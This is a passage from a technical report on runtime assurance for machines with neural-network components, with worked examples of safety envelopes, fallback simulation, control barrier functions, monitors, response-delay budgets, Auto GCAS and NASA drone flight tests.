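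Later work targets individual errors more directly. In their 2026 framework, Dario and colleagues put monitors for the network's own mistakes in a separate category, out-of-model-scope monitoring. Their examples include a detector by Rahman and colleagues for traffic signs that another network has missed, and later monitors that read the network's internal values. Ferreira and colleagues expect predictors to improve when given these values as well as the image.

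To build a predictor for the runway, engineers would need images paired with the aircraft's true position, including images of the shadows and crossings that misled TaxiNet. The predictor could learn from these to flag crossings. It would have no such basis for flagging an error whose cause was missing from the images, such as old markings showing through new paint.

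## Monitoring the behaviour of the whole system

Even if an error passes every check on the images and the estimates, the aircraft must move towards the runway edge before it can leave the runway, and a whole-system monitor can detect that movement. The monitor compares the aircraft's position, heading and speed with the safety envelope, the set of states from which the fallback function can still prevent the hazard. A shadow, old markings under new paint and a fault in the steering controller all trigger the same alarm if they push the aircraft towards the edge, so the monitor needs no information about the neural network or the cause of the error. Errors that do not endanger the aircraft trigger no alarm.

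The Robotarium is a laboratory of small wheeled robots that anyone can program over the internet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that checking every program in advance would take the operators far too long. The laboratory instead treats each program as a black box and alters its commands when they would make robots collide.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety functions are easier to verify than the primary function because they do not have to perform the task well, and that verifying them gets no harder as the primary function grows more complex. They caution that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system whose primary function already deserves some. They also advise against using it where a simple controller could do the job, because it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

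### Safe now and still recoverable

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the safety limit now, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep meeting the limit indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time. The safety envelope is the safe set of the fallback function.

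On the runway, suppose that the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline. It is rolling at 10 m/s and pointing 5° away from the centreline, and the fallback function brakes at 2 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

$$s=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{10^2}{2\times 2}=25\ \text{m}$$

where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. If the heading stays the same, the aircraft moves 25 × sin 5° = 2.18 m sideways while it stops. The fallback function must therefore start by the time the aircraft is 7.82 m from the centreline, and earlier if there is any delay before the brakes act. At 9 m the aircraft is still inside the limit, but braking will bring it to rest at 11.18 m.

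The latest starting point changes a great deal with speed and heading:

| Speed | Pointing 2° outwards | Pointing 5° outwards | Pointing 10° outwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 9.78 m | 9.46 m | 8.91 m |
| 10 m/s | 9.13 m | 7.82 m | 5.66 m |
| 15 m/s | 8.04 m | 5.10 m | 0.23 m |
| 20 m/s | 6.51 m | 1.28 m | None |

An aircraft that points 10° outwards at 20 m/s will cross the limit even if it starts braking on the centreline. A single line painted at 7.82 m would therefore be too late for a fast aircraft. It would also cause false alarms for one that is 9 m out but already heading back. The monitor needs a function of the whole state:

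$$h(p,\theta,v)=10-p-\frac{v^2}{2a}\sin\theta$$

Here *p* is the distance to the right of the centreline, and *θ* is the angle by which the aircraft points further right. The value *h* is the room that would remain after an emergency stop. The aircraft is inside its envelope while *h* is at least zero. If the aircraft points back towards the centreline, the last term drops out and *h* is 10 − *p*. A mirror-image formula covers the left side.

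The envelope is specific to one fallback function. A fallback that also steered towards the centreline might save an aircraft that braking alone could not. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest envelope that any permitted control could achieve. A fallback can also do worse than the formula assumes. Suppose the nosewheel stays turned 2° outwards during braking, on an aircraft with 5 m between its front and rear wheels. The heading error then grows from 5° to 15° over the 25 m, and the aircraft moves 4.33 m sideways instead of 2.18 m. Either the fallback has to straighten the wheel or the monitor has to allow for the curved path.

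### Simulating the fallback function

A short formula describes the envelope for a straight stop, but there may be no such formula for an aircraft in flight or a vehicle whose brakes and steering interact. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback function forward from the present state, many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm that tests each command before the system carries it out. Let *x* be the present state, *u*<sub>des</sub> the command from the primary function, *u*<sub>b</sub> the command the fallback function would give, and *F* the equations of motion, which turn a state and a command into the next state.

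1. Calculate $x_0=F(x,u_{\text{des}})$, the state that the system would reach if it obeyed the primary function for one step.
2. From there, simulate the fallback function for *N* steps, using $x_{i+1}=F(x_i,u_{\text{b}}(x_i))$.
3. Accept the primary function's command if every state from $x_0$ to $x_{N-1}$ lies in the constraint set *C* and the last one, $x_N$, lies in the backup set *B*. Otherwise, apply the fallback function's command.

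The backup set contains states in which the system can stay safely for ever, so the simulation can be finite. For a taxiing aircraft, these are the states in which it stands still on the runway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers might use circles it can fly repeatedly over clear ground. Designers of a spacecraft might use a set of safe orbits.

Suppose the monitor on the runway repeats this test every half second while the primary function keeps commanding the same speed and heading. The aircraft moves 0.44 m sideways between tests. At 7.00 m from the centreline, its next position would be 7.44 m and a stop from there would end at 9.61 m, so the monitor accepts the command. At 7.44 m, its next position would be 7.87 m and a stop from there would end at 10.05 m, so the monitor rejects the command. The aircraft brakes at once and comes to rest at 9.61 m.

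The guarantee works by induction. Each accepted command leaves the aircraft in a state from which the simulation has already found a safe stop, so that stop remains available if the next command fails the test. Hobbs and colleagues conclude from this that engineers need not verify the fallback function itself. If it fails to find a new safe path, the system can follow the last one that passed. Engineers must still verify the simulation, the test and the software that follows the stored path.

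Simulation also adapts easily to changed conditions. If rain halves the available braking to 1 m/s², engineers change one number, and the latest starting point moves from 7.82 m to 5.64 m. An envelope computed in advance might have to be recomputed. However, predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run. The simulation also checks the path only at separate moments, so the path could leave the constraint set and return between two checks. A finer time step or a slightly tighter limit deals with this.

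Simulating a single path means assuming that the equations are exact. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) simulated a range of possible paths instead. A spacecraft simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology had to keep pointing within a set angle of a fixed direction while a person with a joystick gave it potentially unsafe commands. Unknown turning forces disturbed the craft, and the monitor assumed only their maximum size. At each update, it calculated a box in the space of possible states, large enough to contain every state that the disturbances could produce. It accepted a command only if all the boxes along the fallback's path stayed within the limit and the last one fitted inside the backup set.

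Such calculations are often too slow for a moving machine. Abate and colleagues used a property of the equations to find two opposite corners of each box with one simulation of twice as many variables. The monitor updated about ten times a second and took about 1 ms per update, roughly a hundredth of the available time. The guarantee holds only while the real disturbances stay below the assumed maximum.

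### Control barrier functions

A monitor that switches controllers leaves the command alone until the last moment and then applies full braking. A control barrier function allows a gentler response, in which software makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the state in the safe set. Engineers write the system's motion as

$$\dot{x}=f(x)+g(x)\,u$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state *x* changes, *f*(*x*) is the change that would happen with a command of zero, and *g*(*x*) describes the effect of the command *u*. They then choose a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter sends the system the command

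$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\ge 0$$

The first part selects the command closest to *u*<sub>des</sub> from the set *U* of commands that the machine can carry out. The second part is the safety condition. The gradient ∇*h* lists how steeply *h* changes with each part of the state, so the first term of the condition is the rate at which *h* rises or falls. The function *α* increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The condition therefore allows *h* to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on the boundary.

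The function *h* from the runway example, the room left after an emergency stop, can serve as a barrier function. Let *u* be the aircraft's acceleration, between −2 and 2 m/s², and keep the outward heading constant. Differentiating *h* gives

$$\dot{h}=-v\sin\theta\left(1+\frac{u}{a}\right)$$

With *α*(*h*) = *γh*, where *γ* is a positive constant, the safety condition becomes a limit on the acceleration:

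$$u\le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v\sin\theta}-1\right)$$

In this example, *γ* is 0.5 per second and the controller is set to hold 10 m/s while the aircraft points 5° outwards. At 5 m from the centreline the acceleration limit is +1.24 m/s², so the filter changes nothing. The limit falls to zero at 6.08 m, where gentle braking begins. An aircraft still doing 10 m/s would have to brake at 1.06 m/s² at 7 m, and at the full 2 m/s² at 7.82 m, where *h* is zero. With *γ* = 2, braking would begin at 7.39 m and build up more sharply. Engineers choose *γ* to balance a smooth response against room for the primary function.

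The condition is useful only if, at every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies it. Here full braking always satisfies it. The simpler choice *h* = 10 − *p*, the present distance to the limit, would fail. Its rate of change depends on the speed and heading but not directly on the acceleration, so no choice of *u* could change whether the condition holds at that moment. *h* has to include the stopping distance so that braking affects its rate of change.

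The Robotarium uses a filter of this kind to prevent collisions. Its robots move simply enough that engineers can work out the safe set in advance. In more complicated systems, finding a suitable *h* is the hard part, and available methods often produce a safe set much smaller than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that combines the two approaches by simulating the fallback function and applying the barrier condition to points along the simulated path. Engineers then need only a small backup set, but the fallback function must be smooth and the filter needs more computing time.

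A proof about *h* covers only the hazard that *h* describes. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examined how such a filter around a neural-network controller could satisfy the US military's airworthiness criteria. It found that the filter could only partly meet a criterion on eliminating hazardous software behaviour, because the filter covers only the hazards written into its constraints. For example, a filter for the runway edge does not protect against a parked fuel truck. Adding a second barrier function for the truck also requires showing that some command always satisfies both functions.

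Rowanhill and colleagues also list the evidence engineers would need for each barrier function, including a reviewed safety constraint, validated models of the vehicle, a table of the largest disturbances and known delays in the controls. The list is long, but nearly all of it concerns the vehicle and its surroundings, which engineers know how to study, rather than the network.

### Rules about behaviour over time

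An envelope judges the state at one moment. Some dangerous behaviour shows up only over a period, such as an aircraft that keeps pointing towards the edge without correcting itself. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, precise enough for software to turn a rule into a monitor. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, give a rule about heading that can be written as

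$$\Box\big(|\theta|>10^\circ\ \rightarrow\ \Diamond_{[0,\,9\,\text{s}]}\ |\theta|\le 8^\circ\big)$$

The square means "at every moment", the arrow "if this, then that", and the diamond "at some moment within the next nine seconds". The bars around *θ* mean that the direction of the error does not matter. Together, the symbols mean that whenever the aircraft points more than 10° away from the runway's direction, it must return to within 8° of it in at most nine seconds. The monitor can be little more than a timer that starts when the error exceeds 10°, resets when the error falls to 8° and raises an alarm at nine seconds.

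Writing such rules takes care, because a tool that generates a monitor from a formula will reproduce any mistake in the formula. The formula that He and colleagues print uses an "until" operator in place of the arrow and the diamond. Taken strictly, it requires the error to be either above 10° or at most 8° at every moment, so a harmless error of 9° would violate it. Their explanation, however, is that a large error must not persist for about ten seconds, which matches the version above.

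The time limit must also suit the runway. An aircraft heading 10° outwards moves 7.8 m sideways in nine seconds at 5 m/s, and 15.6 m at 10 m/s. At the higher speed, it could start on the centreline and cross the 10 m limit before the alarm. The rule can reveal a persistent fault, but the envelope must still determine when the aircraft brakes.

### SYSAI and R2U2 on the runway

In NASA's work on runway tracking, numbers such as ten degrees and nine seconds come largely from SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), a program that studies the whole aircraft in simulation before it operates. SYSAI builds a statistical model of how the starting conditions affect the outcome, and uses it to choose the next simulation. It concentrates on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe runs, where one more result is most informative. He and Schumann report that each run down the runway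 takes about three minutes, so testing every combination would take far too long.

In one analysis, He and colleagues varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and recorded how far it strayed from the centreline. Hardly any runs stayed within 30 feet (9.1 m), around half stayed within 40 feet (12.2 m), and all stayed within 50 feet (15.2 m). Starting to the left of the centreline worked much better than starting to the right, possibly because of the training data, the camera's position or the controller. SYSAI drew a boundary around the starting conditions that kept the aircraft within 40 feet, and a monitor can store this boundary as a simple shape such as an ellipse.

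This boundary is a different kind of safety envelope from the one calculated earlier. It describes where the aircraft can start with the neural network in control, so retraining the network would change it. The stopping envelope depends only on the aircraft, its brakes and the surface. The 40-foot boundary therefore helps in deciding whether to start using the network, but is a poor basis for deciding when to brake.

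The second tool, R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit), checks whether the resulting rules hold while the aircraft moves. It filters the incoming signals, evaluates temporal-logic formulas and can combine evidence into probabilities. It typically runs once or ten times a second and can run on a dedicated chip to reduce the load on the flight computer. It can check rules on heading and position, and whether the aircraft reaches the far end of the runway in a reasonable time. It can also break the steering signal into frequencies to detect an aircraft that weaves slowly from side to side or a nosewheel that vibrates.

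He and Schumann extended the usual response to an alarm. They had two neural networks for the same task. SYSAI had shown that one was more accurate overall and the other was less sensitive to dirt on the lens. If the active network breaks a rule, R2U2 first checks whether the other can take over, and uses the fallback function only if neither is suitable. They also limited how often the system may switch.

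This could keep the aircraft moving where a simpler design would stop it. It also makes the choice of network depend on the active network's own estimate of the aircraft's position. One rule selects the first network when that estimate places the aircraft far enough to the right of the centreline, and another selects the second when it places the aircraft to the left. A biased estimate could therefore keep the wrong network in control.

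The rules also depend on the quality of the analysis behind them. In the SYSAI analysis, the success rate dropped after 14:00, yet the operating-hours rule described earlier allows the system to run until 14:30. Neither study reports how many dangerous runs the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm, and both used only a flight simulator. They are good evidence that whole-system analysis can supply thresholds and reveal unexpected weaknesses, but they do not measure how much protection the monitor provides.

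### Forecasting a safety metric

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) describes a monitor that uses a learned model to make predictions during operation, whereas SYSAI does its analysis beforehand. The model uses the AI component's recent outputs and the operating context to forecast a safety metric, a number that shows how close the system is to breaking a safety requirement. On the runway, the metric could be the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The forecast is probabilistic. For example, it might give 8 m as the most likely distance in three seconds' time, with a 10% chance of more than 10 m. Designers would choose the probability at which the monitor raises an alarm.

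The study compared four deep-learning forecasting models on an aviation case and a driving case, over different forecast horizons. It measured how accurately they predicted the metric and violations of the requirement, how fast they ran and how much computing power and memory they used. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for forecasting series of measurements, predicted imminent violations most accurately in both cases, with acceptable delay and computing demands.

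Such a model forecasts what will happen if the primary function stays in control, while a simulation of the fallback function shows whether the system can still be saved. To be useful, the forecast must leave enough time for the fallback to work. In the runway example, an aircraft at 7.82 m that does not brake will cross the limit 2.5 seconds later, so a forecast covering only two seconds would come too late, even if accurate.

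The model can learn from examples how a network's errors and the controller's reactions develop together, which no equation of motion describes. But the model is itself a neural network, so the earlier objections to learned monitors apply to it, and it also relies on the AI component's outputs. It is better suited to giving an early warning that slows the aircraft down than to making the final decision to stop.

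### Auto GCAS on fighter aircraft

The best-known whole-system monitor in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects aircraft from their pilots' errors and incapacity. NASA's EVAA architecture grew from it. Auto GCAS treats the pilot as the primary function. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began, and compares this path with a digital map of the ground. It does not try to judge whether the pilot is awake, distracted or confused. On the F-16, the recovery always rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

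AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, says the system uses GPS and the terrain database and acts at the last instant. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it acts when the predicted recovery path, with a safety buffer, touches the terrain, and it hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The system is therefore simulating its fallback function forward, using a manoeuvre simple enough for engineers to verify in advance and familiar enough for pilots to trust.

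An event over Arizona in May 2016 shows how little time there can be to act. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g while flying at over 400 knots. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor called three times for him to recover, and at about the third call Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

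The system has to wait that long because an early recovery would disturb pilots who fly low on purpose. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. An automatic pull-up would be dangerous during in-flight refuelling and unwelcome on landing, so the system does not act in either case. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or, for low flying, choose a setting with smaller buffers and less protection.

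To define a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The team measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would only just clear the ground. It used these flights and the pilots' ratings to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In a dive as steep as the student's, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 1,350 feet of height.

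The 1.5 seconds is a design rule. It does not show how many nuisance activations have occurred in service, and the public accounts cited here give no count. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a reliability of 98% increased test pilots' trust, but they do not say what the figure measures. They also report one pilot's view that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. If so, a high rate of false alarms would lead to deaths as well as inconvenience, because pilots would fly without the system's protection.

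Saves are better documented, but the record is incomplete. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes the Arizona event as the fourth confirmed save since late 2014. Hook and Skoog later gave the figure of nine lives mentioned earlier. Popular Science reports two more cases, over a training range in Nevada, in which pilots lost consciousness and the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. The Air Force Safety Center credits the system with saving both pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, refers only to "numerous" pilots saved on its *Auto GCAS* page.

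Even a single total would depend on who counted, because counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* covers three incidents with the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska as definitely due to the software.

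DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), from the US military's media service, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, which Auto GCAS is designed to prevent. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that two of the Navy's aircraft types will follow. A more recent system also protects against mid-air collisions and plans manoeuvres for both hazards together, so that avoiding another aircraft does not send the pilot into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues note that this gives better manoeuvres than separate monitors can, but takes a lot of money and time.

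Auto GCAS shows that a monitor can rescue a system even if it contains no model of the primary function. Unlike many AI systems, it can get the data it needs from the aircraft's own instruments and from terrain positions, which engineers can store in advance because mountains do not move.

### Knowing the state of the system

The main objection to whole-system monitoring is that the envelope calculation can be correct and still use the wrong position. As the first section noted, a monitor that relies on the network's estimates shares their bias. If the estimates place the aircraft 2 m too close to the centreline, the monitor starts the brakes at an estimated distance of 7.82 m from the centreline, but the actual distance is 9.82 m and the aircraft stops at 12 m.

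NASA's studies only partly solve this problem. In one, He and colleagues suggest giving R2U2 trustworthy outside data, such as redundant sensors or input from a pilot, but their trial mainly used the system's own signals. In another, He and Schumann add a navigation component such as GPS, but state that they do not treat its measurements as verified.

The usual reply is independent sensing, as in the Collins Aerospace design. GPS, wheel-speed sensors and a compass have errors too, but engineers can often put limits on these errors and move the threshold inwards by enough to cover the worst combination. Suppose that the position may be wrong by 0.5 m, the heading by 1° and the speed by 0.2 m/s, and that the brakes may deliver only 1.8 m/s² instead of 2. The worst case is then a stop from 10.2 m/s at a heading error of 6°:

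$$10-0.5-\frac{10.2^2}{2\times1.8}\,\sin 6^\circ = 6.48\ \text{m}$$

The aircraft must start braking at a measured 6.48 m instead of 7.82 m. This 1.34 m margin is needed because knowledge is imperfect, and it reduces the primary function's room by the same amount on each side of the runway. Barrier functions can include the same kind of margin. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy the safety condition for every disturbance within the stated limits.

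The margin works only while the errors stay inside those limits. If a GPS signal reflected from a hangar puts the measured position 5 m too close to the centreline, the aircraft will already be 11.48 m from it when the monitor reads 6.48 m. The monitor therefore also needs to detect when its own sensors have failed, and the designers must decide what should happen when they do.

Auto GCAS does not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a recovery based on false data could roll a fighter upside down and pull it into the ground. This avoids causing a crash but leaves the pilot unprotected. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) covers an F-16V that crashed into the sea off Taiwan without Auto GCAS installed. In it, a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence, explaining that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer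 and could not have acted if that computer had failed. A taxiing aircraft has a better option, because it can usually stop when its position is no longer known.

Independent sensors also provide more information about the aircraft than about its surroundings. GPS and a stored map can locate the runway edge, but not a vehicle that has just driven onto the runway. The monitor needs the vehicle's position and speed to include it in the envelope. If the only source for these is a camera and a neural network, the monitor again depends on the AI component, and a larger margin will not help if the network has missed the vehicle. A lidar check like the one in Perception Simplex can supply the missing position, within the limits described earlier.

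## Responding to an alarm in time

An alarm only helps once the machine has acted on it. According to the calculation in the previous section, an aircraft rolling at 10 m/s and pointing 5° outwards must start braking by 7.82 m from the centreline to stay within its 10 m limit. That figure assumes the brakes act instantly. On a real aircraft, the brakes take effect some time after a threshold is crossed, and the aircraft keeps moving towards the edge in the meantime.

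### The delay budget

Engineers divide the response into parts and give each part a share of the available time. For the taxiing aircraft, the shares might be as follows.

| Part of the response | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The next position measurement arrives | 0.10 s |
| Computation | The monitor compares the state with the safety envelope | 0.05 s |
| Confirmation | Two more measurements have to agree | 0.20 s |
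| Switching | The switch connects the fallback function | 0.05 s |
| Actuation | Pressure builds up in the brakes | 0.10 s |
| Total | | 0.50 s |

The aircraft moves sideways at 10 × sin 5° = 0.87 m/s, so it covers 0.44 m in half a second. The monitor must therefore raise its alarm at 7.39 m instead of 7.82 m. If the total delay is 2 s, the latest trigger point moves in to 6.08 m. In general, the response is fast enough if

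$$t_{\text{sense}}+t_{\text{compute}}+t_{\text{confirm}}+t_{\text{switch}}+t_{\text{act}}<\frac{h}{v\sin\theta}$$

where *h* is the room that would remain after an emergency stop, *v* the speed and *θ* the outward heading. At 7 m from the centreline, *h* is 0.82 m and the right-hand side is 0.94 s. A response that takes 0.5 s will keep the aircraft within its limit, and one that takes 2 s will not.

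The same delay costs more at higher speed. For a heading of 5° outwards, the latest trigger points are:

| Speed | No delay | 0.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 9.46 m | 9.24 m | 8.58 m |
| 10 m/s | 7.82 m | 7.39 m | 6.08 m |
| 15 m/s | 5.10 m | 4.44 m | 2.48 m |
| 20 m/s | 1.28 m | 0.41 m | None |

These figures are optimistic because they rely on the heading staying at 5° during the delay. The primary function is still steering then, and it may be causing the problem. If it holds the nosewheel 2° outwards at 10 m/s, on an aircraft with 5 m between the front and rear wheels, the heading grows by 4° every second. With that growth, the latest trigger point is 6.43 m for a delay of 0.5 s and only 1.25 m for a delay of 2 s, even if the fallback function straightens the wheel as soon as it takes over.

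The budget has to use the longest time each part can take. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by learned models, warns that designing safety functions around average delays is not enough, and that a correct command can be unsafe if it arrives too late. If the computation in the runway example usually takes 0.05 s but occasionally 0.30 s, the threshold has to be 7.17 m. The survey also recommends giving each measurement a maximum age and each command an expiry time, so the system does not act on old data.

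In the pendulum system described earlier, the variation in timing came mainly from the neural network. Nesti and colleagues found that a round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, while reading the sensors, computing the instability index and choosing a controller together took at most 0.006 ms. The fallback controller does not have to wait for the network. It calculates a command in every cycle, even when it is not in control, so switching to it only requires selecting a command that already exists. A fallback that had to start up first would add its start-up time to the response time.

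Engineers can also test the complete chain from detection to response. Nesti and colleagues drove their rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s and checked that the monitor stopped it in time. They chose the speed limits for the outer and middle zones by experiment, because the wheels slipped and slid on the smooth floor.

### Waiting for confirmation

Designers have more freedom over confirmation than over the other four parts, and may be tempted to make it long. The image check described earlier wrongly rejects 1% of its images, or about one every ten seconds. If the errors are independent and the system responds only to three rejections in a row, these errors trigger a response only about once every 28 hours. The extra confirmation delays the response by 0.2 s, which allows another 0.17 m of sideways movement.

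Errors in successive images are rarely independent, because a shadow that causes a false rejection in one image is usually still there in the next. If half of all false rejections are followed by another, three in a row occur about every 80 seconds. Waiting longer then helps little but uses up just as much of the margin.

Confirmation also delays the response to real problems, often by more than the minimum number of images it requires. A monitor that detects fog in 70% of foggy images needs 6.4 images on average to reject three in a row. A rule that accepts three rejections in any five consecutive images would respond sooner but raise more false alarms.

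In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations, Brat and Pai (2023) ask for a monitor that detects an impending violation early enough for the fallback function to preserve safety. They add that a higher rate of false warnings may be tolerable where more is at stake. This suggests setting the confirmation period last, after engineers have worked out how much time the other parts need, and limiting it to the time left.

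A mild action during the wait recovers some of the margin. If the aircraft brakes gently at 1 m/s² during a 2 s confirmation period, it slows to 8 m/s and needs less room for any emergency stop that follows. This moves the latest trigger point from 6.08 m to 7.04 m. If the alarm proves false, the aircraft has lost only 2 m/s.

### Choosing a fallback action

Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies of monitors for learned components stop once the monitor flags an error and do not investigate what the system should do next. The possible actions differ in how long they remain safe and in what they require in order to work.

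| Action | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an output and hold the last good value | A single bad estimate | The held value soon becomes out of date |
| Reduce speed | Doubt about the estimates, with room to spare | The primary function still steers |
| Use another sensor | A faulty or obscured camera | Does not help if the scene itself confuses the network |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Persistent errors | Needs a source of position that does not rely on the network |
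| Stop | A machine that is safe at rest | Can create a new hazard, such as a collision from behind |
| Hand over to a person | A decision that can wait | Too slow for many hazards |

The system can hold a value only for a limited time, because the aircraft drifts away from it within seconds. When that time runs out, the system has to take a stronger action.

Reducing speed is useful mainly because it gives the system more time to respond. An aircraft at 6 m from the centreline, rolling at 10 m/s and pointing 5° outwards, has 2.1 s before it must begin an emergency stop. If it brakes to 5 m/s straight away, which takes 2.5 s, it can roll for another 4.2 s before it must begin the stop. The system can use those 6.7 s to confirm the alarm, obtain a better position estimate or alert the pilot.

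Ferreira and colleagues also describe attempts to repair the input, for example by using another neural network to remove haze from an image, and to get a sharper view from a sensor that is too slow or uses too much energy to run continuously. Either could let the primary function continue. But both take time, and a network that repairs images can make errors too, so an aircraft close to its limit should not wait for the result.

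In runtime assurance, the standard response to an alarm is to switch to a simpler controller, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that this is hard to apply to perception. Many machines have no simple controller that can work without learned vision. Their designers tend to choose between emergency braking and handing control to a human driver, and neither is reliably safe on a motorway.

Responding to an alarm is easier when the machine can stop safely. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and wait for help, and so can an industrial robot arm that holds nothing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives examples of robots that cannot simply stop because they are balancing, supporting a person, or holding a hot or fragile object. They may first have to put down the load or move slowly to a stable position. Even a taxiing aircraft cannot stop safely while it is crossing a runway on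 which another aircraft is about to land.

On the runway, a fallback that applies the brakes has to work for only a few seconds. An aircraft in flight must keep operating until it lands, which may take minutes or hours, so its fallback needs working sensors, control surfaces and power for all that time, and a place to land within reach. Brat and Pai recommend verifying the fallback from every state in which the monitor might activate it, and ensuring that whatever condition disabled the primary function cannot also disable the fallback.

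### NASA's automatic mitigation flights

NASA tested fallback actions for an aircraft that has to stay in the air. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues) describes 115 flights of an eight-rotor drone. On the first 61, between August 2021 and July 2022, the monitoring system recorded the action it would have taken but had no connection to the autopilot. On the other 54, up to October 2023, it could send commands to the autopilot.

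The system ranked three actions by urgency:

1. Land immediately, for example after losing satellite navigation or when the battery had less than 200 seconds of flight left.
2. Fly to an assigned landing point, for example after losing the pilot's radio link.
3. Hover, when the drone came within 50 feet (15 m) of an obstacle.

It also estimated how likely the drone was to go out of control and how much harm it would do to people below. It used these estimates to choose one of the two kinds of landing or no action.

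When several hazards occurred together, the system chose the most urgent action. In one flight the drone approached a crowd and a building at the same time, and the system sent it to the assigned landing point instead of making it hover. A separate function checked that the autopilot could carry out each command before passing it on. Hovering required healthy navigation and velocity data, and flying to a landing point also required valid coordinates, but the autopilot could land from any state.

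The most urgent action was not always obviously safe. Later in the same flight, the system ordered an immediate landing while the drone was in a narrow corridor between two buildings, with a dense crowd below. The buildings and the crowd were simulated, so nobody was in danger. The function that checked commands confirmed that the landing mode was available, but it did not check whether the ground was clear.

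Response delays varied widely between hazards. The system compared the drone's position with the obstacles twice a second and assessed the risk of losing control once a second. Ancel and colleagues report that the autopilot responded almost immediately in nearly all cases. However, the monitor treated the autopilot as failed only after its regular "heartbeat" signal had been missing for more than ten seconds. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers over 100 m in that time, so this timeout would offer little protection near a building.

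The flights are good evidence that a separate system can detect several kinds of hazard, rank the responses and take command of a real aircraft. They provide much less evidence about recovery, because the pilot took over after each action and flew the drone past the hazard, and the tests did not examine how well the autopilot flew after changing mode. The fallback actions were also modes of the unassured autopilot that the system was monitoring. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full design would need an independent, highly assured controller in case the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft.

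### Handing control to a person

A human fallback adds the time needed to notice the alarm, understand the situation, decide and act. During the NASA flights, pilots typically took control within seconds, but they were watching the drone and expecting the hazard. If a pilot in the runway example needs 3 s, the alarm has to sound at 5.21 m. If the pilot needs 10 s, the alarm has to sound before the aircraft has left the centreline, which no threshold can guarantee.

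*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns collisions, loss of balance and other rapid physical hazards to automatic protection, and leaves people the decisions they have time to make, such as whether to resume. For a handover to work, the person must know what the machine is doing, what hazard it has detected, what actions are available and how much time remains. The survey also recommends recording whether the person has accepted control, because otherwise the person and the machine may each wait for the other to act. For example, a pilot reading a checklist may hear the alarm and assume that the aircraft is already braking.

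An automatic fallback should therefore usually act first, and a person should take over afterwards. On the runway, the aircraft would brake at once, and after it had stopped the pilot would decide what to do next.

### Tempe, 2018

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a design relies on a person to respond in the last second. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car approached at 45 mph (20 m/s) and hit her at 39 mph (17 m/s).

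The automated system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 m away. On a dry road, a car braking at 7 m/s² can stop from 45 mph in about 29 m. The system could have started braking more than three seconds after detecting her and still have stopped in time.

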